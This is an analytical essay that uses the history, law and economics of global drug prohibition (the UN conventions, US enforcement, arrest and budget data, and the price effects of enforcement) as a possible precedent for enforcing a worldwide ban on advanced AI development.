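# Global drug prohibition as a precedent for how a ban on advanced AI might be enforced

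## The drug treaties and the national laws that enforce them

Global drug prohibition is a system of treaties and national laws under which almost every country forbids people to make, sell or possess certain drugs outside medicine and research. Its core is three United Nations conventions, adopted in 1961, 1971 and 1988. Political scientists call this a prohibition regime, meaning a set of international rules that requires states to forbid and punish an activity, including when private individuals carry it out. Earlier prohibition regimes banned piracy and the slave trade.

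Some people propose a worldwide ban on developing advanced artificial intelligence. Like drug prohibition, such a ban would have to bind private companies and individuals in nearly every country, so sixty years of drug enforcement may be a guide to how it could be enforced. The value of that precedent depends first on what the drug treaties require governments to do and what governments chose to add in their own laws.

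### From The Hague to Vienna

The United States started the treaty process by initiating a meeting of governments in Shanghai in 1909 to discuss the opium trade. The governments made no attempt to apply criminal law to the trade, according to IDPC's *The UN Drug Control Conventions* (2015), a primer from a network of drug policy organisations. Twelve powers then signed a binding treaty at The Hague in January 1912. Its terms, as given in the official British translation in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *The International Opium Convention, 1912, and Subsequent Relative Papers* (1921), were mild by today's standards. Article 9 required the signatories to pass pharmacy laws confining morphine and cocaine to "medical and legitimate purposes", but they had to use only their "best endeavours" on licensing and record-keeping. Article 20 required them only to examine whether they could make illegal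 possession an offence.

Over the next two decades governments set up a system to supervise the lawful drug trade, mostly through the League of Nations. According to Boister's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, a legal introduction written for the UN, an exporter needed a certificate from the importing country, each state filed a yearly estimate of its medical needs, and its stocks had to stay within that estimate. A 1936 treaty required severe penalties for traffickers, but few states joined it. Throughout, international bodies supervised governments, and only governments dealt with individuals. Lawyers call this arrangement indirect control, and it is still used today.

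By the late 1940s the treaties overlapped badly and did not cover the growing of coca or cannabis. In 1948 the United States proposed a single treaty to replace them. The early drafts contained provisions that governments would not accept: an international body able to revise a country's estimates without its consent, a closed list of seven countries allowed to export opium, and a mandatory embargo against states that broke the treaty. Some of these were dropped during the drafting and the rest at the 1961 New York conference, which delegates from 73 states attended. Opium-growing countries wanted weak controls on crops, countries with drug industries wanted weak controls on manufacture, and the Soviet bloc objected to any strong supervisory body. The United States, France and Sweden were among those pressing for stronger controls.

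The surviving treaty is the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975), cited here as amended in 1972. Its central rule, Article 4, obliges the parties to "limit exclusively to medical and scientific purposes" the production, trade, use and possession of listed drugs. The treaty also brought crops under control, requiring any state that permits opium growing to license the farmers and buy their whole harvest through a government agency. A state could reserve the right to tolerate old customs temporarily, but quasi-medical opium use had to end within 15 years of the treaty coming into force, and coca chewing and non-medical cannabis use within 25.

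The Transnational Institute (TNI), a research group that wants the 1961 treaty revised, considers it a break with the past because it imposed penal duties on governments, controlled plants and abolished traditional uses. The treaty texts support this, except that the 1936 treaty had already tried penal duties. According to Boister's account of the negotiations, governments refused to let an international body coerce them but accepted, in the same treaty, a duty to punish people at home.

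The 1961 lists covered opiates, cocaine and cannabis but not LSD, amphetamines, barbiturates or tranquillisers. The United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1976), which states concluded in Vienna in 1971, extended international control to those drugs. Some countries changed their own laws while the treaty was still a draft. Canada put LSD under federal control in 1969, and the United States rewrote its whole drug law in 1970. Membership of the treaty is now close to universal. vLex's *Convention on psychotropic substances*, a copy of the UN treaty register, lists 184 parties.

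The trafficking convention that the United Nations (1988) adopted in Vienna in December 1988 targeted the business around drugs and added no new drugs to those already controlled. States must criminalise organising and financing the trade, laundering its proceeds, and supplying equipment or precursors (chemicals, usually with lawful uses, from which drugs are made) to people known to be making drugs illegally. They must also make it possible to confiscate the proceeds. Several clauses, which have no counterpart in the 1912 treaty, govern how prosecutors and courts handle cases. A court may infer knowledge and intent from the circumstances. Prosecutors should use their discretion "to maximize the effectiveness of law enforcement measures". Time limits for prosecution must be long, and officials considering parole must bear in mind how serious the offences are.

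### The lists and the medical exception

Each of the three conventions lists the substances it controls, and a UN body can change these lists without amending the treaty. The numbering is easy to misread because Schedule IV is the strictest list under the 1961 convention, while Schedule I is the strictest under the 1971 one.

| Convention | List | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Schedule I | morphine, cocaine, cannabis | licences, prescriptions, yearly estimates, a permit for each import or export |
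| 1961 | Schedule II | codeine | as Schedule I, with looser rules for retail sale |
| 1961 | Schedule III | medicines with a little codeine | lighter trade and reporting rules |
| 1961 | Schedule IV | heroin (also in Schedule I) | Schedule I controls, plus a ban outside research if the state thinks it best |
| 1971 | Schedule I | LSD | research and very limited medical use only |
| 1971 | Schedules II to IV | amphetamine, diazepam | medical and scientific use under licence, with lighter reporting lower down |
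| 1988 | Tables I and II | ephedrine, acetone | monitoring of trade and seizure of suspect shipments, no general ban |

Cannabis was also in Schedule IV until 2020, when the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN body that decides which drugs go in each schedule, removed it from that schedule but kept it in Schedule I.

The medical exception is large. The Single Convention's preamble describes narcotic drugs as indispensable for the relief of pain, and most of its articles regulate a lawful industry that makes and ships them. No article defines "medical and scientific purposes", so governments can interpret the phrase differently. Most European countries allow methadone as a treatment for heroin addiction, while Russia makes that treatment a crime.

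The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can add a drug to the 1961 convention's lists without a new treaty or a vote in any parliament. The process starts when a state or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the UN Secretary-General. The Commission may add the substance if the WHO finds that it is liable to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to drugs already listed, or that it can be converted into one. The decision binds each party on the day it receives notice. A party may appeal to the UN's Economic and Social Council within 90 days, but the listing stands during the appeal and the Council's decision is final. The 1971 convention gives parties more leeway. The Commission needs a two-thirds majority of its members and may weigh economic and social factors against the medical ones. Parties have 180 days before a decision takes full effect, and a party that pleads exceptional circumstances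 can opt out of some of the controls, though it must penalise breaches of the rest. Each drug the Commission adds under either convention therefore extends the criminal law of well over a hundred countries.

### The duty to punish

Article 36 of the 1961 convention lists eighteen acts, from cultivation to export, that each party must make "punishable offences" when committed intentionally. Serious cases must carry adequate punishment, "particularly by imprisonment". The list includes possession and purchase, without distinguishing a dealer's stock from a user's supply. Some governments concluded that the article was aimed at trafficking, because nearly all the surrounding words describe trade. On that reading, a state had to forbid a user's possession, as Article 33 requires anyway, but did not have to prosecute it.

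Article 3(2) of the 1988 convention removed most of this flexibility by requiring each party to make possession, purchase and cultivation "for personal consumption" a criminal offence. The term "criminal offence" is narrower than "punishable offences", a requirement that a state could arguably meet with an administrative fine.

Yet the same paragraph opens with an escape clause, which makes the duty to criminalise possession for personal use subject to each state's "constitutional principles and the basic concepts of its legal system". The 1961 wording was "constitutional limitations", which suggests an actual constitutional bar. "Basic concepts" is looser, and a government can argue that proportionality or personal autonomy is one of them. Colombia's Constitutional Court enforced a principle of this kind when it struck down the penalties for carrying a personal dose in 1994. The duty to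 criminalise production and sale, in Article 3(1)(a), has no such clause.

The treaties do not require prison for users either. Both allow treatment or education in place of conviction for personal-use offences. They also permit any party to be harsher than the text demands, as does the 1971 convention. Krajewski (1999), in *How flexible are the United Nations drug conventions?*, argued that governments around the world modelled their prohibitionist policies on the conventions. That is a fair account of which acts are crimes, but it explains much less about the length of sentences, which the treaties leave almost entirely to national law. They do not require a country to jail people for years over a few grams.

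### Who does what

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a political body of 53 states elected by the Economic and Social Council, sets policy and decides on the lists. A WHO expert committee of pharmacologists and doctors reviews substances and recommends where to place them. The International Narcotics Control Board reviews precursors.

The Board has thirteen members, who sit as individuals and may not hold posts that would compromise their impartiality. The Council elects three from candidates nominated by the WHO and ten from candidates nominated by governments. The members check each country's estimates of its medical needs and monitor compliance. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, a later body that the conventions do not mention, provides the staff, gathers statistics and helps governments draft laws and train police.

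None of these bodies can arrest anyone, search a building or seize a shipment. Article 2 of the 1988 convention also bars each party from exercising, on another's territory, powers that the other's law reserves to its own authorities, so one country's police may not step in for another's. National governments therefore carry out every raid and prosecution under the treaties, with their own budgets, courts and usual practices.

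### How outsiders put pressure on a state

When a government fails to meet its treaty obligations, the Board can follow the steps in Article 14 of the Single Convention. It first proposes consultations or requests an explanation, in confidence. It can then call for remedial measures or propose a study inside the country, which the government may refuse. If these steps fail, the Board can bring the matter before the other parties, the Commission and the Council. As a last resort, it can recommend that the parties stop shipping drugs to or from the country, which requires the votes of two thirds of its whole membership.

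States do not have to follow the recommendation. An embargo would also stop only lawful shipments, so it would affect hospitals but not smugglers. Drafters in the 1950s wanted a mandatory embargo, and a 1953 opium protocol included one, but the main opium-producing states refused to back it. The Board does have some binding authority over legal supply. Once it notifies exporting states that a country has imported more of a drug than its estimate allows, they must not authorise further exports of that drug to the country for the rest of the year, unless the estimate is revised or the drug is needed to treat the sick.

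The United States has applied harder pressure. A 1986 law required the president to withhold half of most aid from every major drug-producing or transit country until he certified that it was cooperating, and to oppose loans to any country he refused to certify. The United States denied Colombia certification in 1996 and 1997. Late in 1997 the Colombian Congress lifted a constitutional ban on extraditing citizens, as American officials had long demanded. Since 2002 the president has instead published a yearly list of major countries and singled out those that have "failed demonstrably" to meet their obligations under international drug agreements. He makes this judgment even though the UN drug treaties give him no role in assessing other countries' compliance. Only the countries he singles out face penalties, which he can waive.

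In the September 2026 round, the grades seem to have depended at least as much on a country's relations with Washington as on its record on drugs. The list named 23 countries, including China, India and Pakistan (The Express Tribune, *Trump flags China, India, Pakistan in 23-country drug list*, 2026). Being listed is not in itself a finding of failure. President Trump found that Colombia and Bolivia had failed, but he voiced confidence in their new governments (Knox, *Colombia and Bolivia 'failed demonstrably' to counter illegal drugs*, 2026). He blamed Colombia's previous president for that country's failure and said he would consider lifting the finding if Colombia made progress on "aggressive coca eradication" (Alsema, *US maintains Colombia "failed demonstrably" in fighting drug trafficking*, 2026). Washington cut no aid this time and was adding some (Santos, *Colombia Stays on the US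 Drug Blacklist*, 2026). Venezuela came off the failing list after two decades, which Trump credited to renewed security cooperation with Caracas.

### The American statutes

Much of the evidence on how drug enforcement affects a legal system comes from the United States, where Congress passed the Harrison Narcotics Tax Act in December 1914. Hamilton Wright, one of the three American delegates at The Hague, had campaigned for a statute to match the 1912 convention. The act took the form of a tax because lawyers of the time doubted that Congress could regulate medicine directly. Anyone who imported, made, sold or dispensed opium or coca products had to register, pay a dollar a year and record transfers on official forms.

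The tax and registration law still let doctors prescribe in the course of their professional practice. Treasury agents did not consider keeping an addicted patient supplied to be professional practice, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Webb v. United States* (1919), so the law became a ban for those patients.

Unlike earlier federal drug laws, which were framed as taxes, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 rests on Congress's power over interstate commerce. It sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse, their accepted medical use and the dependence they cause. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use in the country. The attorney general can add a drug without a new act of Congress, after a medical evaluation by the health department. If a treaty obliges the United States to control a substance, the attorney general must schedule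 it even without the usual findings, so a vote by the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs in Vienna can lead directly to a change in American criminal law. Simple possession is a federal crime that carries up to a year in prison for a first conviction. The 1961 and 1988 treaties permit this penalty but do not require it. The Drug Enforcement Administration, founded in 1973, enforces the act nationally, but state and local police make most of the arrests, under state laws that largely copy the act's schedules.

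## What escalation means and why a ban on willing trade can produce it

Escalation is growth in a ban's scope, penalties, investigative powers, budget or use of force. These often grow at different speeds, and some can shrink while others grow, so anyone who says drug prohibition escalated needs to say which grew and when.

Scope is the range of substances and acts that the law forbids. It grew in the United States when President Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act, which put fentanyl-related compounds in Schedule I, according to the Office of National Drug Control Policy's *National Drug Control Strategy* (2026). It shrank in the 24 states that have legalised cannabis for adults since 2012, according to the Marijuana Policy Project's *2026 Cannabis Arrest Report* (2026). Penalties also move both ways. Those states dropped theirs, but in June 2026 Louisiana made some cannabis possession a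 felony punishable by a year in jail, according to *60 Percent of All Marijuana Arrests Nationwide Occurred in These Ten States* (2026) by NORML, which campaigns for legal cannabis.

Investigative powers are the hardest of the five to measure because they are permissions, such as permission to search a car or send in an undercover officer. A rough measure is how much evidence police need before they may act. Budgets are easier to measure, if one corrects for inflation and separates enforcement spending from treatment spending. Force covers armed raids, the use of soldiers, and deaths. By May 2026, American military strikes in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific had killed more than 190 people suspected of "narcoterrorism", according to an IDPC analyst quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *White House Issues 2026 National Drug Control Strategy* (2026).

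Escalation means that the state responds more strongly to each offence. Growth in the raw numbers is not enough to show it. If drug use and arrests both double, enforcement is steady, because the police response to each offence hasn't changed. A government can escalate and later back down. A ratchet is a form of escalation in which powers grow under pressure and don't return to their earlier level when the pressure eases.

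Neither is the same as a slide into authoritarian rule, in which courts and elections stop constraining the government. Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down the penalties for carrying a personal dose while the state was still fighting the Cali cartel, and American voters have legalised cannabis in many states. A long drug war may leave a later government with tools it could use against its opponents, but that claim needs separate evidence.

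### Offences without a complainant

Most police work on theft or assault starts when a victim reports it. In a complainantless offence such as a drug sale, nobody calls the police, because the buyer and seller both want the deal and have reason to hide it.

In *The Limits of the Criminal Sanction*, the legal scholar Herbert Packer (1968) thought lawmakers should take this into account before making anything a crime. To establish what criminal punishment is good for, he imagined a rational lawmaker deciding whether to punish conduct such as marijuana use, bank robbery and tax evasion. The two of his tests that matter most for drugs are whether police can enforce the law evenly and whether enforcing it would severely strain the criminal process. Packer thought drug laws did badly on both, largely because police who receive no complaints have to go looking for the crime.

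To find it, they usually need someone inside the trade, often a person already facing a drug charge who trades information for leniency. Prosecutors can offer more leniency when the sentence would otherwise be longer, so harsh penalties make informants easier to recruit, and police who rely on informants have a reason to defend harsh penalties. Alternatively, an officer can pose as a buyer. American courts generally let police provide the opportunity for a crime, and a defendant can plead entrapment only when the police created the crime themselves.

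An undercover purchase usually catches only the seller. To reach the supplier, investigators need phone records, wiretaps, bank data or a home search, and these methods expose people who have done nothing wrong, such as relatives who share the house.

Packer's argument explains which methods police use, but something else must explain why a government would keep using more of them. Police can ignore an offence that nobody complains about, as they mostly do with private card games for money. A government can also repeal a ban, as the United States did with its national ban on alcohol after less than fourteen years.

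### Why weak results lead to more enforcement

One possible explanation is how agencies measure their work. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), American police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025, so the public can see that most reported property crimes go unsolved. Nobody can calculate the same rate for drug sales, because nobody reports the ones police miss. Agencies can still count arrests and seizures, but these rise when police work harder, whether the trade grows or shrinks.

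The Drug Enforcement Administration's public *Data and Statistics* page shows a running count of drugs seized. A rise in that count might reflect better police work or more drugs being trafficked, and an agency can use either as a reason to ask for money. It is less clear how strongly such incentives affect the police. Jason Ortiz of the Last Prisoner Project told Filter, in *What the Latest Chaotic FBI Data Say About US Drug Arrests*, that police inflate cannabis arrests to protect their budgets. Paul Armentano of NORML thought police were more likely to play them down, because the public has turned against such arrests. Both are campaigners and were guessing, and both could be right about different places. The incentive is more direct where police keep the property they seize.

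Displacement also creates pressure for wider rules. When enforcement moves the trade to another place, route, product or supplier, legislators can either leave the displaced trade alone or extend the law to cover it. Listing fentanyl-related compounds as a group is one such extension, because a chemist could otherwise alter the molecule slightly and sell a version that isn't listed. The 1988 convention extended control to precursors and laundered money, and according to TNI, Washington saw the UN's 2000 convention on organised crime as a natural extension of the 1988 one. Each extension may be reasonable on its own, but each also takes the law further from the drug itself and into businesses such as banking and solvents, where lawful customers far outnumber traffickers.

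Describing drugs as a security threat changes which methods look acceptable. A government normally arrests and tries smugglers, but it may attack them if it sees them as enemies. The Trump administration designated eight cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. According to the Office of National Drug Control Policy's *National Drug Control Budget* (2025), this gave the administration "new authorities and additional tools". It later designated illicit fentanyl and its core precursors as weapons of mass destruction.

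In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American government grew through two world wars and the Depression, the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the public accepts emergency powers during a crisis and that the government gives up only some of them afterwards. The rest stay because by then the new agencies have staff and clients, courts have approved the new powers, and people have got used to them. The government therefore enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one.

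A ratchet is harder to test for in drug policy than in war. Wars end on a known date, so a historian can compare the government before and after. The drug trade has no such date, and officials can always say that the crisis continues. A test therefore has to look at a period when the pressure eased and see what the government gave back.

### Why the bans on piracy and the slave trade worked

In *Global prohibition regimes*, the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann (1990) compared the drug ban with other worldwide bans, including those on piracy, slavery and the killing of endangered animals, to find out why some come close to eliminating their target and others do not.

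Nadelmann argued that most of these regimes develop through the same stages. At first, most societies regard the activity as legitimate in some circumstances, and states often take part. Then jurists, religious groups and other campaigners redefine it as an evil. Next, they press all states to criminalize it and sign treaties against it. If they succeed, a fourth stage begins, with criminal laws and police action in much of the world. A few regimes reach a fifth stage, in which the activity survives only on a small scale in obscure places. The bans on piracy and the slave trade reached this stage, but the drug ban stopped at the fourth.

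Moral conviction and the interests of powerful states do a lot to get a ban adopted, on this account, but they do not settle whether it works. That depends mainly on the activity itself and on how well police and courts can get at it, both of which technology can change. Nadelmann thought criminal law works badly against activities with these features:

- They need only cheap, common materials and little skill.
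- They are easy to hide.
- Nobody is likely to report them.
- Demand for them is strong, and customers will not readily switch to something else.

Drugs have all four, while piracy had almost none of them. A pirate needed a ship, a crew and a port where he could sell the cargo, and his victims, their insurers and their governments all complained loudly.

The slave trade is a harder case because it had willing buyers and sellers, it paid well, and its victims had no one to complain to. Ships went on carrying captives to Cuba into the 1860s, more than fifty years after Britain banned its own trade in 1807. But the trade was hard to hide, since slave ships were large and had to cross an ocean, and plantation owners held slaves in plain view. The British navy stopped ships by force while the British government pressed other countries to close their markets. Once those markets closed, the trade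 ended and the navy no longer had slave ships to stop.

This suggests that a ban can escalate and still succeed, so the use of force is not in itself a sign of failure. It also suggests that force can recede when the ban works. The worst combination is an activity that police cannot suppress and a government that keeps trying to suppress it. Nadelmann's theory explains why police cannot suppress some activities, but not why governments respond to failure by doing more. Possible explanations for that are agency incentives, displacement and Higgs's ratchet.

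### What the American figures show

The United States has the longest usable records. The arrest figures below are FBI estimates taken from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Estimated arrests for drug abuse violations by age group, 1970-2006*, its fuller yearly series (2021), and, for 2024, OpenCrime's *Drug Arrest Statistics 2024*. The rates are those totals divided by the population.

| Year | Drug arrests | Per 100,000 residents (rounded) |
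|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 415,600 | 200 |
| 1977 | 642,700 | 290 |
| 1979 | 558,600 | 250 |
| 1989 | 1,361,700 | 550 |
| 1991 | 1,010,000 | 400 |
| 2006 (peak) | 1,889,800 | 630 |
| 2024 | 822,488 | 240 |

Arrests fell by 13% in the late 1970s and by a quarter between 1989 and 1991, then rose to a new peak each time. Until about 2006, this pattern resembles a ratchet. Whether or not police powers also shrank, total arrests have since more than halved, and arrests per person are now slightly below their 1979 level.

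Recent drug arrest figures are unreliable. The FBI made no national estimate of arrests for 2021, according to Drug Policy Facts, and Filter reports that different FBI tables for 2024 give drug arrest totals between 822,000 and 1.8 million. No reliable total for 2025 has appeared. NORML's *Marijuana Possession Arrests Comprised Over 20% of All Drug-Related Arrests in 2024* (2025) reports 204,036 cannabis arrests in 2024. That number rose to 218,152 in 2025, though slightly more police agencies sent in data.

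Cannabis accounts for roughly two thirds of the fall in all drug arrests since 2007. Police made more than 870,000 cannabis arrests that year, and the number has since dropped to about 204,000. Part of the rest reflects a general decline in arrests. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* puts all adult arrests in 2024 at 44% below their 1997 peak, and drug arrests fell by 48% over the same years.

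The type of arrest changed too. Arrests for sale or manufacture fell by about a third between 1989 and 1999, while arrests for possession rose by about a third, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Estimated number of arrests, by type of drug law violation, 1982-2006*. Rewarding police for the number of arrests could explain this shift, since users are easier to catch than suppliers, but so could police answering complaints about drug use in the street. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

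The federal drug control budget followed a different course. The next table's figures up to 2000 come from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Department of Justice Drug Demand Reduction Activities* (2003), those for 2003 from Drug Policy Facts, and the later ones from the Office of National Drug Control Policy's *National Drug Control Budget* (2024). The conversion to 2023 dollars uses the US consumer price index. "Enforcement" means what the government calls supply reduction, which covers domestic policing and prisons, interdiction, and work abroad.

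| Fiscal year | Total, $bn at the time | Total, 2023 $bn | Enforcement, 2023 $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1.5 | 5.0 | – |
| 1992 | 11.9 | 25.8 | – |
| 2000 | 17.7 | 31.3 | – |
| 2003 | 17.1 | 28.2 | 16.3 |
| 2016 | 26.9 | 34.1 | 19.7 |
| 2020 | 39.7 | 46.7 | 24.8 |
| 2021 | 38.4 | 43.2 | 19.8 |
| 2023 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 19.4 |

TRAC's *DEA and Overall Trends in Federal Drug Expenditures* reports that the federal drug budget, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled between 1988 and 1992 and then grew by only 16% over the next six years. The early figures are uncertain. The Media Awareness Project's *Keeping Score* describes how the White House budget office asked agencies in 1985 to estimate their drug spending back to 1981, and how officials kept adjusting the tables afterwards. The government has also changed what it counts, so comparisons between 2000 and 2003 are rough.

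Since 2016 the headline total has risen mostly because spending on treatment grew by about three quarters after inflation. Enforcement spending jumped after 2016 with a surge in interdiction money, then dropped by a fifth in a single year, and was no higher in 2023 than in 2016. The Office of National Drug Control Policy's *2026 National Drug Control Strategy Released* (2026) gives the current total as about $44 billion, which is less in real terms than in 2023. The Drug Enforcement Administration lost posts between 2024 and 2026, though the Department of Justice has asked for an 11.3% increase in its funding for 2027.

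On these two measures, American drug enforcement escalated sharply in the 1980s and has since levelled off or declined. Even so, enforcement alone cost nearly four times as much in 2023 as the whole drug budget did in 1981. The two measures are also a poor guide to how much force the government uses. It began killing suspected smugglers at sea in 2025, when arrests were far below their peak and the drug budget was flat.

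### Whether rising harm explains it

A simpler explanation is that drugs did more damage, voters demanded action, and governments responded. This fits the 1980s fairly well. Crack cocaine spread in American cities from the middle of the decade, and drug arrests rose by 65% between 1986 and 1989. American Heritage cited federal cocaine seizures as evidence of the crisis's severity. These had been a pound or two a year half a century earlier and were still under 500 pounds in 1970. But seizures are poor evidence of severity, because they also rise when the government spends more on searching for drugs.

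Other periods fit less well. Drug use among young Americans fell substantially between 1979 and 1992, while arrests nearly doubled. Harm may still have risen in those years if crack was more harmful than what it replaced. But that would not explain the years from 2009 to 2019, when overdose deaths rose from about 37,000 a year to about 71,000. Over that decade, arrests for possession fell by 0.4% and arrests for sale and manufacture by 32%, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Drug Arrests Stayed High Even as Imprisonment Fell From 2009 to 2019* (2022).

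Alarm also needs some mechanism to turn it into coercion, and a government can respond to harm without coercion. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter show in *Change is Possible* that the international system worked mainly by regulation until 1961, although people had worried about opium for decades. Friedrichs argues in *International drug prohibition* that disapproval of drugs does not lead to coercion until a formal ban specifies which substances and acts to punish. The growth of treatment spending since 2016 is a recent example of a government responding to a worsening drug problem largely without coercion.

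Cannabis is the clearest comparison so far. American adults reported using it at or near record levels in 2025, according to the NIH's *Elevated use of cannabis, nicotine among U.S. adults continues into 2025* (2026). Yet arrest rates fell by an average of 86% in the states that legalised it, according to a Marijuana Policy Project count reported in Law360's *Legalizing Pot Leads To Fewer Arrests, Report Says* (2026). Enforcement in those states followed the law rather than the amount of use. But cannabis is among the less harmful of the banned drugs, and the voters who legalised it mostly no longer feared it, so the comparison shows little about how a government behaves when the public is frightened.

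Better evidence would come from when police powers grew and which crimes police used them against. If harm drives escalation, we would expect new powers to follow rises in deaths or violence, and legislatures to repeal some of those powers where the harm subsides. If the ban itself drives escalation, we would expect powers to keep growing even after the harm subsides. We would also expect the same police forces to use more informants and wiretaps against drug sales than against equally damaging crimes that victims report.

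## Why enforcement raised prices but did not end supply

A ban makes drugs more expensive than they would be in a legal market. Many people infer that more enforcement raises prices further, and that enough of it would end the supply. These are three separate claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

Drug prices are hard to compare because a dealer who runs short often dilutes the stock and charges the same. Researchers therefore use the price per pure gram. If a gram of powder costs $100 and half of it is cocaine, a pure gram costs $200.

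### How much the ban itself adds

The obvious way to measure a ban's effect is to compare what the farmer receives with what the user pays. *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (Miron, 2003) reports that the coca leaf needed to make a gram of pure cocaine cost about 50 cents in Peru, while the gram sold for $122 in the United States, 262 times as much. For heroin, the ratio was 844.

Miron thought these ratios exaggerated the effect, because legal goods have large mark-ups too. An espresso drink in Boston cost at least 126 times the farm price of its coffee, and a beer in a bar cost 556 times the price of its barley. If legal cocaine and heroin had the same mark-up as espresso, street cocaine would cost only about twice the legal price and street heroin about six times. If they had the same mark-up as ground coffee in a grocery, street cocaine would cost 80 times the legal price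 and street heroin hundreds of times.

Miron also compared street prices with those in the small legal trade in cocaine and heroin for medicine and research. He estimated that street prices were about four times as high for cocaine and perhaps nineteen times as high for heroin. Much of the difference comes from an adjustment for the legal suppliers' monopoly profits. Without it, street cocaine cost about the same as legal cocaine.

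Illegal sellers also avoid some costs. Miron estimates that taxes, safety rules, employment law and advertising make up roughly half the price of a legal product, and drug dealers pay almost none of these costs. But they pay far more for transport. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, noted that a courier firm would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smuggling a kilogram of cocaine on the same trip added about $13,500 to its price. The total effect of enforcement on drug prices is uncertain in size, but few dispute that it raises them.

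### Charging for risk

The standard explanation of these mark-ups comes from *Risks and Prices*, a 1986 article by the economist Peter Reuter and the policy scholar Mark Kleiman. Dealers can lose their stock to the police, go to prison, or be robbed or shot by other criminals. They take those risks only if the price makes up for them, just as miners expect more pay than people who do similar work above ground. Enforcement therefore works rather like a tax. If police consistently seize a third of all shipments, smugglers send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users will buy, and users pay for the extra half kilogram.

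Caulkins and Reuter broke down the retail price of cocaine in 1990 on these lines:

| Part of the price | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1 |
| Importing | 12 |
| Retail labour | 13 |
| Higher-level labour | about 3 |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8–11 |
| Money laundering | 2–4 |
| Packaging, processing and storage | about 2 |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24 |
| Compensation for the risk of violence | 33 |

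The share for violence comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the cocaine market there was near its peak, so it may be too high for calmer times.

The model also explains why most of the mark-up occurs at the bottom of the chain, although the big fortunes are made at the top. In a hypothetical case from Caulkins and Reuter, a smuggler who wants $5 million a year for the risk and moves 500 kilograms needs $10 a gram. A street dealer who wants $50,000 and sells half a kilogram needs $100 a gram.

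Increasing the danger to smugglers adds little to the price of each gram, because they spread the cost of that risk over large loads. Increasing the danger to street dealers would add more, but there are too many for the police to threaten most of them. About a million Americans sold cocaine at retail each year, which implies some 3,300 in a metropolitan area of a million people. Police consider arresting a few hundred dealers at once a large operation. For reasons like these, Reuter and Kleiman expected tougher enforcement to do little against cocaine and marijuana. They made an exception for heroin, where they thought the police had been much more effective at restricting use.

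Dealers may not respond to risk as neatly as the model assumes. They may take years to notice that sentences have gone up, and people are generally poor at weighing a distant, uncertain punishment against money today. Caulkins and Reuter still thought the model was right on average and in the long run, but a drug market can stay out of equilibrium for a long time.

### What a higher price does to sellers' revenue

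A higher price is useful to the government only if people buy less. The price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. Economists call demand inelastic when this figure is between 0 and −1, which means that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, built a theory of enforcement around this number. They started from what a seller in a competitive market has to charge:

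P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Here c is the cost of supplying one unit legally, A is what the seller spends to avoid arrest, F is the penalty per unit in money, and θ is the odds of getting caught (the chance of capture divided by the chance of escape). If police catch one shipment in three, θ is one half, and the seller must produce one and a half units for each unit sold. More policing raises θ and longer sentences raise F, and either change raises the price.

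How a higher price affects sales depends on the buyers. Suppose dealers in a town sell 1,000 grams at $100 a gram, and enforcement raises the price by 20%. If the price elasticity of demand is constant, the quantity sold is multiplied by 1.2 raised to the power of that elasticity.

| | Before | After, elasticity −0.5 | After, elasticity −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per gram | $100 | $120 | $120 |
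| Grams sold | 1,000 | 913 (−9%) | 761 (−24%) |
| Sellers' revenue | $100,000 | about $109,500 (+10%) | about $91,300 (−9%) |

When demand is inelastic, successful enforcement reduces drug use but sends more money to the drug trade. Dealers as a group do not get richer, because competition among them forces the extra revenue to go on guards, bribes, lost shipments and compensation for prison. This spending brings more people and resources into an illegal business. Dealers who escape arrest do make a windfall, because the price has risen to cover the losses of those who are caught.

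Economists' estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs centre on about −0.5, according to Becker and colleagues, though they vary widely and none is very reliable. At that elasticity, the theory implies that even if policing cost nothing, fighting the drug trade would benefit society only if each unit of drugs did more than twice as much harm to others as it was worth to the user. Someone who believes heroin does that much harm can accept the model and still favour enforcement. Demand also tends to respond more to price over the long run than over a few months, because fewer people start using a drug that stays expensive. One study of opium use in colonial Taiwan found an elasticity of about −0.5 in the short run and −1.4 in the long run.

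Becker and colleagues preferred to legalise drugs, tax them heavily and punish only sellers who evade the tax. The tax could keep the price at or above its present illegal level, and the government would collect money that dealers now spend on avoiding the police. Their argument assumes that legalisation would not itself greatly increase demand, though they admitted that the evidence on this was unclear. It also assumes that the state can collect the tax. Miron thought, from experience with alcohol and tobacco, that a tax could double or triple a price without creating a black market. Such a tax might keep cocaine near today's price, if the lower estimates of how much prohibition raises it are right, but it probably could not do the same for heroin.

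### Why destroying crops barely moves the street price

Governments have often tried to cut off drugs at the source, but the crop accounts for little of the street price. In figures that Caulkins and Reuter used, a kilogram of pure cocaine cost $800 at the farm, $2,400 on leaving Colombia, $19,000 in bulk in Los Angeles and $122,000 on the street. If a campaign against coca doubled the farm price and each dealer along the chain passed on only the extra cost, the street price would rise by $800, or less than 1%. Seizures and thefts along the way would make the increase slightly larger.

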